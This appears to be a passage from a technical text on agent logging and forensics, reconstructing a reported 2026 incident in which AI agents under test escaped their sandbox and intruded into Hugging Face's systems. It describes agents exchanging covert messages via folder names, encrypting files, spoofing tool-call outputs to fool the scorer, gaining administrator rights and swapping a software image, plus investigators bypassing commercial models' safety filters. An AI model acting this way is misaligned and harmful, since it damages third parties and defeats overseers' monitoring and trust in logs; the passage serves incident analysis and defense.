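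The six-month minimum could also affect the retention plan above. Article 19 covers the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. If a company builds effect recording into such a system, those logs may include the effect records and any file contents in them. The company might then have to keep the contents beyond 30 days unless data protection law required their deletion. If the recorder stored only paths, hosts and results, the company would have much less sensitive material to protect for those six months.

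## Reconstructing a real incident from partial records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to find and exploit flaws in software, and some of the tasks appear to be impossible. The agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July while looking for a way to pass. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July.

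At least some of the code never existed as a program file. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes a line in which Python unpacks a compressed program and executes it directly. Investigators had to work from whatever other records survived, and no single party had all of them:

| Evidence | Who held it | Contents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on its own servers | Who ran the agents, and why |
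| Logs from an outside machine | Hugging Face, after retrieving them | Commands the agents ran from there | Only some of the logs survived |
| Internal trajectories and system logs | OpenAI | Tasks, reasoning and tool calls | No link to Hugging Face until 20 July |
| A selection of trajectories and a copy of the agents' messages | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 trajectories and over 70,000 messages and files | Missing times, missing activity and some false outputs |
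| Working files in two public repositories | A security company | 510 files, including source code | Less than nine hours of activity, much of it encrypted |

### How Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions

The most useful logs came from a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over a code-testing service that a customer was running at the cloud provider Modal and directed the attack from there. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine while stopping the intrusion.

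Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July. According to the summary Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, staff matched the logged actions to shell commands and evaluation submissions, then compared them with records from Hugging Face's own servers. They recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

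The outside logs matter most for the first two days, when the agents hadn't yet entered Hugging Face's production systems and so its own logs presumably contained little of their activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July, together 28% of the total.

The total includes only what Hugging Face could recover, so the real number may be much higher. The agents had encrypted some of the recovered material, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a language model that anyone can download, to decipher most of it.

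Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so not every action had a side effect. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half.

Different logs also produce different timelines. Dubach puts the first recovered command with administrator rights on an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's August technical report dates the first code execution on the Modal machine to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. If both accounts refer to the same machine, OpenAI's records may lack the earliest commands, or the companies may define administrator access differently.

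### Using models to read the logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running language-model agents over the whole action log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first had blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which avoided the blocks and kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The disclosure doesn't give an error rate for the analysis.

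*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Many of the trajectories were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

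One of these agents missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of trajectories. A third summarised an episode in which an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but often had to rely on the agents' judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

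### Connecting the attack to OpenAI

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew a good deal about what the intruders had reached but not which company or model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own infrastructure. According to OpenAI, nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

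Stolen credentials revealed the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the host name of OpenAI's package repository, an internal server from which agents install software.

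The two companies therefore made the match four days after the announcement and nine days after the agents entered production. It could have taken longer, because the activity that triggered OpenAI's alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face.

The records lacked a link between the effects on Hugging Face's servers and the tool calls in OpenAI's trajectories. Process ancestry can attribute actions only within a single machine, and the two companies' records shared no identifier. The credentials provided the link only because the agents had left copies where OpenAI later looked.

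Missing records explain only part of the delay. On 27 June, an alert had already led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package repository to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines the models' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

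### What the trajectories added

The agents had turned the package repository into a message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues 1.2 million entries from the board and the trajectories of most of the agents that had used it. About 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them joined the attack, though Hugging Face's July report had referred to the intruder as "the agent".

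The trajectories also changed the explanation of the motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face believed that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions, but within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They thought the answer was useless on its own because the scoring software would check their trajectories and reject it if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test did not check trajectories.

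OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The researchers' account is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going, but it depends on the models' written reasoning and on another model's reading of it. Records of effects could hardly have shown which account is right, because an agent looking for answers and one looking for scoring details could open the same files.

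The trajectories were also incomplete. When an agent's container reset, its recent activity disappeared from the trajectory, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the trajectories for the action that created each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the trajectories contain only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

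OpenAI supplied approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. That ruled out a simple match by time, so the researchers estimated the missing times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because on 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy significantly, but they had no trajectories from 19 July with which to check.

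OpenAI also chose which period the researchers investigated, provided all the data, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that no removal affected their conclusions, except in the cases marked in the text. Their access was unusually good, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

### Tool calls that never ran

At least 96 of the trajectories, about 7%, contain tool calls with false output. In one, the agent appears to run `echo REAL; sleep`, which should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls, so they could run a different command from the one in the trajectory.

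All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Subtler cases could have escaped notice. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the example, unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log entry after the harness wrote it.

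A kernel recorder would have logged the program that actually started, but only if the agents couldn't access the recorder. On 9 July, two agents gained administrator rights on the virtual machines that hosted their containers. They could have accessed a recorder inside the same virtual machine, which is where AgentSpy runs auditd.

### Questions that effects could answer

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before anyone could explain it. The company had to find out which servers the agents had used, which credentials they had read and what data they had copied, all of which are effects. By 16 July it had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and begun replacing credentials. This doesn't prove that a record of effects alone would have been enough to contain the intrusion, since the recovered logs also contained commands.

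Some conclusions depend on finding no log entry for an action. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. The reliability of this claim depends on how completely its servers logged reads. The claim also covers only customer content, and OpenAI found that the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories.

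In another part of the incident, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package repository with their own version in an attempt to get a machine in the test to fetch and run it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any machine had fetched the false image. Investigators could learn the plan from the agents' code, but they needed records from the repository and the machines that used it to establish whether the plan worked.

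A list of connections isn't always detailed enough to show what an agent did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent had sent every destructive request to cloud services with the setting `DryRun=True`, which makes the service simulate the action. A kernel log would contain similar connections for simulated and real deletions.

### What the source code revealed about purpose

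The agents had used two public repositories on Hugging Face to store their tools, the output of their commands and stolen files. The security company HiddenLayer, which was monitoring such repositories, copied 510 of the 544 objects listed in its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). The page for its longer paper, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, also says 510 were retrieved but gives the total as 547. The uploads began at 17:01 on 11 July and spanned eight hours and 36 minutes.

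One of the recovered tools searched a whole group of servers for terms that named the test suite and the organisation behind its grading service. In an effect record, this would look like a broad search of Hugging Face's systems and could equally be someone looking for customer data or passwords, but the search terms in the code show what the agents were looking for.

Other tools made the purpose harder to judge. Some listed everything in a cloud account or went through stored copies of hard drives, which seems unnecessary for passing a test. HiddenLayer found nothing in the files that distinguished this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims. It also couldn't tell why the agents had changed one container image.

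The files contained at least three versions of the code for logging in to the servers. HiddenLayer's analysts described a highly capable actor with limited memory and no coherent strategy. They listed several possible explanations, including that many copies of a model had worked in parallel. The trajectories later confirmed that hundreds of agents had taken part, which probably explains much of the repetition. The source code showed what each tool did, but not how many agents had written the tools.

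HiddenLayer could not read many of the files because they were encrypted. Its collection also has no record of the agents' first entry into Hugging Face, which happened before the earliest upload. An investigator with only these files would have had detailed evidence about one evening but almost none about how the incident began.

### How far the case applies to ordinary agents

The incident happened under unusual conditions, so it can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would attack another company or falsify a tool call. OpenAI had switched off safety filters, assigned hacking tasks and allowed some agents to work for far longer than its public products do. In OpenAI's runs of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure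 can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with a production harness and instructions.

It also can't show how much of an ordinary session investigators could recover. Few companies could spend $400,000 on reading logs, but most wouldn't need to, because a session with one agent and 16 tool calls is much easier to reconstruct than the work of hundreds of agents that encrypted their files and shared their tools.

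Evidence can be split between two companies even without an attack. When the order summary uploads its totals, the reporting site records a request from the company's network address, while the command and the user's request stay in the company's trajectory. If someone at the site later questions a total, the two organisations have to match their records by time and address, which may fit several runs. The program could avoid this by sending a random identifier with the upload, and the harness would save the same identifier with the tool call. A malicious program could leave the identifier out or copy one from another run, so identifiers would help mainly with honest mistakes.
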